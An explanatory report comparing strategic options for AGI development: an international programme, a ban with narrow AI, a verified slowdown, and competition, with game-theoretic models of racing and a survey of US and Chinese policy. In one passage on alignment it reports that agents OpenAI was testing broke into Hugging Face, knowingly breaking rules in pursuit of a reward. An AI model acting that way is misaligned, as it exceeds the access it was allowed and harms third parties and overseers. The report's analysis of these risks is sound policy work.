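# One international AGI programme, narrow AI, or a race: the strategic options and the case that competition undermines safety

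## What are the options, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all began with the aim of building it, and the United States and China, home to the leading developers, both have a stake in who builds it first. There is a growing literature on whether competing companies should build AGI. Some writers would give the work to a single international programme with safety as its mandate. Others would have nobody build AGI for now, and would put the effort into AI with a limited purpose. Both groups worry that a developer who fears coming second has a reason to skimp on safety.

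### The terms

Authors set different thresholds for AGI, which matters because any ban or monopoly has to specify what it covers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sets a higher threshold for "full" AGI, which must do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and also learn new skills. He admits that no single person meets this standard. Aguirre also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. So there is no agreed example of AGI. A few writers think it has already arrived, while the experts in a large 2023 survey, which Rendall and colleagues cite, gave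 even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Nobody has built one.

Narrow AI does one task or works in one domain. The standard example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins. Narrow AI can be powerful. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player. Aguirre distinguishes narrow AI by its scope, which people can predict even when they cannot predict its results. A chess program may find a move that no person would foresee, but it will only ever play chess. By contrast, GPT-4, a general-purpose model that OpenAI trained to predict text, turned out to have many abilities that its trainers did not intend or expect.

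Tool AI is a wider category than narrow AI. Aguirre breaks AGI down into high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he argues that the danger comes from combining all three. Tool AI lacks at least one of them and stays under human direction. A coding assistant that knows a great deal but waits for a programmer's instructions would qualify, though it is much broader than AlphaFold. A ban on AGI that allowed tool AI would therefore give up much less than one that allowed only narrow AI.

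Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre calculates that, for models of about this size, everyone on Earth would have to do one calculation every five seconds, without a break, for around a billion years. Proposals to restrict AI often use a compute threshold, an amount above which training or running a system needs permission or is illegal. Supporters of these proposals favour restricting compute because it depends on specialised chips that only a handful of companies make.

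Training produces the model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, so theft could undo any arrangement about who may build AGI. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model in November 2026, and one of its two reasons was to protect the weights better, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

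The other reason was alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers intend. Rendall and colleagues write that developers can fail by specifying the wrong objective, or by rewarding the right behaviour without knowing why the system produces it, and then finding that it behaves differently outside training. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite this attack as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Alignment also leaves open whose goals count. Aguirre describes a spectrum from an AI that simply obeys its user to a "sovereign" one, which follows its own goals but acts broadly in the common interest. An AI that mostly obeys but refuses orders that would harm other people falls in between. An AGI that perfectly obeys one company or government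 is aligned with its owner, but everybody else may still have reason to fear it.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. There has been no full example. Loss of control overlaps with misalignment but is a separate problem. OpenAI concedes in its November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

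### Five options

| Option | Who may build AGI | What everyone else may build |
|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Any company with the money and the chips | Anything |
| One national project | A project that one government runs or sponsors | At home, whatever that government permits; abroad, whatever rivals can manage |
| One international programme | A joint project of several governments | If the programme is exclusive, only AI well short of AGI; if not, anything |
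| Ban on AGI, narrow AI allowed | Nobody | Narrow AI and, in Aguirre's version, tool AI |
| Verified slowdown | Several developers, at a limited pace and under outside checks | Anything below the frontier, under lighter rules |

Competition between companies is roughly the present arrangement. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, backed a national project, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Such a project doesn't bind anyone abroad, so it either replaces the race between companies with a race between states or leads to both.

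The most important word in the row for the international programme is "exclusive", which means that members ban comparable development everywhere else under their control. Many proposals called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, include no such ban. They would pool money and researchers and let companies continue their own development, which may be good for science but does little about a race.

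The slowdown is the most recent of the five options to be worked out as a plan. Its best-known advocate is Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies it would bind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety standards that rise with capability. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The speed limit is the most concrete part. As Mynavi News describes it, a developer with a markedly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. Human researchers would use the time to study the model. Anthropic is trying a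 14-day version on itself.

Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that safe development is possible. OpenAI also wants several competing developers, with evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing the next capability threshold.

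Some proposals don't fit neatly into any of the rows. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and switch to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Frontier training would stop for perhaps ten years, but everyone could keep using existing general-purpose models. This is a moratorium, an agreed halt to a defined kind of development. It would keep AI at its current level of generality rather than return it to narrow systems.

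### Who builds, and how general

Each row of the table combines two independent choices, whether the work is international and whether the AI is general or narrow. For example, a single country could ban AGI on its own territory and build only narrow AI. Several countries could run a joint laboratory that builds only narrow AI for medicine. The United States could build AGI alone or with partners.

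The two main proposals overlap more than their slogans suggest. The best-known exclusive programme, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) proposed in 2023, would leave narrow AI unrestricted and forbid advanced general AI everywhere outside the consortium. A company in a member state would therefore face much the same rules as under a ban on AGI. Aguirre wants international agreements to back his compute limits, and he would let humanity as a whole decide whether to allow more powerful systems once the science and the institutions are ready. The proposals still differ on whether one group should be building AGI in the meantime, and whether anyone could trust that group.

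There are also options between general and narrow AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes best known for a US-led plan called "Intelsat for AGI", includes a suggestion that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and leave everyone free to develop helpful ones such as forecasting. This is differential AI development, which speeds up some capabilities and holds back others. The note describes its technical feasibility as uncertain, with reason, since a model that is good at general reasoning and coding is likely to be good at AI research too.

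### From atomic energy to AI

The idea of a single programme is older than the field of AI. In 1946 American officials proposed an international authority to own and run the dangerous parts of atomic energy while individual countries kept the safe ones, and the United States presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June. The AI proposals divide the field in a similar way. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and MAGIC followed later that year. The American commission called for a national project in 2024, and Aguirre argued for preventing the development of AGI in March 2025. Forethought published its series in January 2026 and said it did not currently plan to continue most of that research. By September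 2026 one of MAGIC's authors was arguing for prohibition. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. In the same month Amodei (2026) first called for a slower pace, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Over 2026, AI began to do a substantial part of the work of improving AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes some 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance but calls that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic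 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Human researchers still direct the work. The competition is also close. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the doubled pace holds across the field, a six-month lead now represents as much progress as a one-year lead did in 2024. Treaties and joint laboratories take years to set up, and faster progress leaves less time to choose one.

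Anthropic measures AI's share of this work with its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index grades tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. No measured area had reached AL5.

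Anthropic produced the 26% figure itself from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. There is no standard method that would let an outsider compare laboratories, and the company acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude could also lead a quarter of the tasks without making a quarter of the progress, because people may still do the most important ones. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

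METR's estimate is better evidence, because it is external and concerns speed directly, but it is also uncertain. METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The underlying tests favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human involvement, and on these figures it has not happened. A real speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times seems the safest reading. METR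 saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further gains over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

The companies have begun to slow some of their work, each deciding independently. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". It complains that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to comparable standards.

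## Why would competition make developers take more risk?

If a developer in OpenAI's position doesn't know how careful its rivals are being, it may take risks that it would avoid if it had no rivals, even if nobody there is reckless. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party responds sensibly to the others but the result is worse for all of them.

How bad the problem gets depends on how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners, how much it minds losing, and who suffers if something goes wrong. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this. The models are useful mainly for finding out what the argument about racing has to assume besides the danger of AI. They can't be used to estimate that danger, because it is one of their inputs.

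### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced the model that most later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so adding safety slows a team down by the same amount. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

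Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader chooses safety level s, and the follower then has two options:

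- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI works with probability s, in which case the follower gets 1 − e. The expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- **Undercut.** To finish first, the follower has to make up for its lower capability, so its safety must be slightly below s − Δ. Its own AI then works with roughly that probability, and the expected payoff is s − Δ.

The follower stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to se ≤ Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the intermediate steps.

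For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind but 0.4 by undercutting. If enmity rises to 1 with the same lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, although neither team wants a disaster in either case. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe without giving the follower a reason to undercut.

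The first example has more than one Nash equilibrium, and 0.4 is the safest. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only its own.) If the follower picks a safety level so low that it would regret winning, the leader has to go lower as well, down to 0.2 at worst. The formula may therefore overstate safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then draw the capabilities at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

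| Teams | Enmity | µ | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk always falls as skill matters more. When µ, the importance of skill, is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Risk also falls as enmity falls. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) get a related result for states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When the rivalry is moderate or the lagging state is weak, the lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

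More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is one of the earliest formal arguments for something like a joint programme. But rivalry is the only cause of carelessness in their model, so a merged team looks safe because of the model's assumptions.

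More surprisingly, the world in the model is safest when no team knows even its own capability, because a team that doesn't know the race is close has less reason to cut safety precautions deeply. But when enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that when capabilities are revealed, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder.

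### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Armstrong and colleagues take enmity as given. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine what the rivals stand to gain. In their model, two countries each choose between a careful "baseline" strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A and the other receives a payoff B. If only one accelerates, the careful country gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

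Whether the countries can cooperate depends on the size of c. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. (The numbers are only for illustration.) If the shared cost is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first in each cell:

| c = 1 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 does better by racing (a payoff of 7 rather than 6). If Country 2 races, Country 1 still does better by racing (5 rather than 3). The same is true for Country 2, so both race and get 5 each, although they would each get 6 if both were careful.

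Now raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else alone:

| c = 3 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, but can each catch a rabbit alone. (RAND uses the more general term "coordination game".) A country now does better by being careful if the other is careful, scoring 6 instead of 5, but still does better by racing if the other races, scoring 3 instead of 1. So there are two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both race, and both countries prefer the careful one.

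In general, racing against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in this example. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c and a stag hunt if it is less.

The difference matters for treaty design. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each country would break a promise to be careful even if it were certain that the other would keep its promise. An agreement therefore needs penalties large enough to make keeping the promise the better choice. Norms are unlikely to be enough. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares forms of governance and concludes that governance below the national level is insufficient when the individual rewards of harmful action outweigh normative sanctions.

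In a stag hunt, neither country wants to break the agreement so long as it trusts the other, but mutual suspicion is enough to start a race. In the second table, Country 1 should be careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that Country 2 will be careful too. If the shared cost were 10 instead of 3, Country 1 would need to be only 20% sure. Verification raises this confidence, and Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation won't be practical without it.

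Supporters of racing usually think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view in a table where a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They dispute this view, partly on the grounds that a country's own behaviour influences whether its opponent races.

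*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of doom must be before building superintelligence is worse than not building it. Suppose that winning has value W, doom has value −D, and whoever builds has a probability q of causing doom. If the rival isn't building, then building has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD and holding back has a value of zero. Building is therefore a mistake when q is more than W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post also notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

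The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who opposes AGI treaties. Ash argues that deterrence worked for nuclear weapons because a country could build them without using them, while building AGI and using it are the same act. A country that held back and lost couldn't retaliate, so he thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post correctly replies that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is. But the badness of losing does affect how much a country needs to trust its rival. Suppose doom has a 20% probability and is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. Ash's worry therefore matters even if the game is a stag hunt.

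The values of W and D are also debatable. A commenter on the post points out that a leader who hopes AGI will save him from ageing and death has a large personal stake in building it soon. The race seems to be a stag hunt for anyone who believes the risk of extinction is 10%, and a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who thinks the risk is tiny or the prize enormous.

The two models also compare different choices. The blog post compares building AGI with not building it, so it bears on a ban. The RAND model assumes that AGI arrives whatever happens and compares careful development with fast development, so it is more relevant to a slowdown, where the careful countries still get the prize in the end.

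### When developers can react to each other

Real developers make choices repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from their existing AI. Repeating a prisoner's dilemma without a known end usually makes cooperation possible, because players can punish cheating in later rounds. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so players may never get the chance to punish cheating.

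This means cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer. In the first table above, racing against a careful rival brings a net gain of 1. Suppose each country settles on one strategy and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will stay careful only if the payoff per round from careful development is at least about 0.11 higher than the payoff from racing. If the chance is 50%, it has to be at least 1 higher. A government that waits for clearer evidence may therefore have less to offer its rival.

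*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or pace themselves. If it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support and waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up.

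Selfish firms may therefore slow down without a government making them, even though they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to others. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make this more likely. However, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Fudenberg and Koh's finding on information favours transparency, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The two results are compatible. Teams that decide only once can use information about a close rival only to work out how far to cut their safety, while firms that can react may also use it to notice when a rival stops holding back. AI companies watch each other constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably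 the better guide to whether transparency helps.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable, starting with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ending with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so reaching the end point later is safer. When the companies race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

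Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls his calibration illustrative, so these figures should not be read as forecasts. He mainly wants to explain why the companies race. Each wants the commercial prize for finishing first and ignores the share of the danger that falls on the others. Gan attributes 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk to the contest for the prize, or 44% if the risk from racing is 25% rather than 75%. But he sets the companies' sensitivity to the prize so that they choose the racing speed he has already assumed. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other motives leave unexplained, and the percentages are only as reliable as that assumption.

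The more robust lesson is that partial measures leave much of the risk in place. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, with no limit on speed, reduces the risk from 75% to 54%. By contrast, if all the companies published their findings immediately, they would voluntarily slow to the coordinated pace, because none of them could get ahead. Gan admits that real open-source releases fall well short of this. A joint programme that pooled its members' research might come closer, at least among its members.

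### What if the assumptions are wrong?

All of these models assume that extra caution slows developers down, but some of it doesn't. Customers want reliable products, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the benefits of reliable systems as one reason why competition doesn't always reduce safety. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could cause a public backlash and set a fast developer back. If careful work made a country more likely to finish first, both countries in their model would be careful without any agreement, but they consider this unlikely. It is more plausible that developers do the safety work that is in their own interest whatever their rivals do. Competition would then eliminate only the other safety work, such as holding back a finished model for months of further tests, but that may be the work that matters most for AGI.

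Another argument is that caution improves safety less than the models suggest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but report this as one of the better arguments for it. Alignment researchers may need advanced AI to study, because results from weaker systems may not carry over, and to do some of the research. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same pace whatever the firms do, and Gan's baseline assumes that stronger AI doesn't make safety research more productive. Both would find less value in waiting if they dropped these assumptions.

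The assumption of a single winner matters because it leaves the loser with so little. In the RAND example, if the second country's payoff rises from 2 to 6, the gain from racing falls from 2 to 1, and a much smaller risk is enough to make cooperation possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins. If the latecomer can copy the winner's work cheaply, coming second may even be better than coming first.

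But if there are several winners, each winner's AI could go wrong, a problem that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. If three companies each build a system that is 90% likely to be safe, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three are safe is about 73%. Dropping the assumption of a single winner therefore weakens the motive to race but increases the number of systems that can fail.

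Models differ on whether the threat of a shared disaster discourages racing, because they describe different situations. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff in the same way and so cancels out, which means even an enormous disaster gives nobody a reason to wait. In the RAND tables, a bigger disaster can make cooperation possible, because if Country 2 is careful, Country 1 can avoid the shared loss by holding back. Once Country 2 is racing, however, Country 1 will suffer that loss anyway, so it gains exactly 2 by joining in, whether the loss is 1 or 3. The cancellation therefore applies to a developer who believes that somebody else will take the risk regardless.

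Even then, the result holds only if a second racer adds no danger. Suppose that one racing country lowers both countries' payoffs by 3, and two lower them by 6. If Country 2 races, Country 1 now gets 1 by being careful and 0 by racing, so it should be careful whatever Country 2 does.

The result changes again if the harm falls mainly on whoever took the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models this as a race between two companies over many rounds. An unsafe move takes a company one and a half steps forward, and a safe move takes it one. At the end, only the winner faces a possible setback, which is more likely the more unsafe moves it has made. If each country in the RAND example suffered a harm of 3 only from its own racing, being careful would be the better choice whatever its rival did. This is the economic case for making developers liable for the damage they cause. Liability works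 for accidents that leave a company able to pay, but not for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. A country that expects others to suffer most of the harm has less reason to hold back than the symmetric models imply.

Finally, the countries may not know the risk, or may disagree about it. If the true shared cost is 3 but both believe it is 1, they will act as though in a prisoner's dilemma. Both will race even if only one is wrong, because a country that correctly believes the cost is 3, but knows its rival believes it is 1, will expect the rival to race and will do the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress common knowledge of the dangers as much as the dangers themselves. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later work for RAND, adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, and finds that they could create conditions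 for cooperation.

Even without rivalry, uncertainty about whether an AI is safe can lead someone to build a dangerous one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five well-meaning developers are each deciding whether a new kind of AI is safe to build. It isn't, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. The most optimistic developer effectively decides for everybody and is also the one most likely to have made a mistake.

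Real developers read the same research and hire from the same pool, so they tend to make some of the same errors, and the true effect is smaller than these numbers. The curse doesn't depend on greed or enmity, so building trust between developers would not alone remove it. They would also have to give weight to one another's judgement, or accept a rule that nobody proceeds until several of them agree. But under such a rule, a single developer who is too pessimistic could block a safe system.

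## Is there a race to AGI, and has it weakened safety in practice?

American officials often say the United States is in an AI race with China. They usually mean a contest over markets, chips and military power. There is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first. The race between American companies is easier to document, but it is hard to tell whether it has made them less careful.

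### What Washington is racing for

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the clearest official call for a race to AGI. Its first recommendation was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Critics pointed out that the Commission gave no evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and that its report contained basic factual errors.

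The Commission published its latest report, with 30 recommendations, in November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Press coverage has focused on chips and data. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports the Commission's findings that the Chinese army wants Nvidia's most advanced chips and that China still has far less computing power than the United States, mainly because of American export controls.

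President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. To win it, the plan would remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres, discourage states from regulating AI and have the government buy more AI. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that officials disagree about whether AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy at the time, said that winning means the world runs on American technology rather than Chinese.

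The Biden administration came closer to racing for AGI. Some of its officials believed AGI might arrive soon and give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first, which was part of why they restricted exports of advanced chips. The Trump administration has since let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that expected the first AGI to settle the balance of power would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the chips to build one.

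Statements from 2026 are just as mixed. Trump declared in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but did not say what winning would mean. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) co-published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The report says that these models are already widely used across the American economy, and that China distributes them to make other countries dependent on it. The chairmen compare the models to the cheap network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American carriers, and their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. Their fear of dependence on Chinese software is different from a fear of Chinese AGI.

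It is also unclear what would count as winning. An article in Lawfare, a site that covers law and national security, argues that AI competition has no fixed endpoint because countries keep accumulating dangerous military capabilities. It adds that knowledge about AI leaks and that rivals copy it quickly. The House report found, for example, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, faster American progress also speeds up China's.

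### What China is aiming at

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent. These advisers see current methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders want AI to raise productivity and help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke find no sign of a Manhattan-type project, and they describe a good deal of safety work, including a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025 with government support.

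Chinese policy documents mostly support this account. The country's main AI strategy, the AI Plus initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the initiative aims to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI on the American model.

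China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* interprets the wording as deliberately cautious, because "exploring" implies neither a deadline nor confidence in any one method. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which need not outperform people. However, one commenter on the forum post noted that five-year plans usually influence the criteria for promoting officials, so even a short mention may matter.

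Other evidence suggests that China takes AGI more seriously than this. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, have said they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan of investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Transformer's sources say Chinese policymakers think of AI as similar to electricity, but Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees it as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

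China's current behaviour may also be a poor guide to its aims. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. But if a chip shortage is holding China back, it might start racing once it had enough chips. Public documents also would not reveal a secret programme.

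Chinese companies are probably following the American frontier as closely as they can while the Chinese state concentrates on putting AI to use. That could change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race might push China into joining one. People have misjudged how close China is before. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American technology shares plunged and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), later analysis suggested that simply extrapolating existing trends would have predicted the model's performance.

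### Who built the story of a race, and what it did

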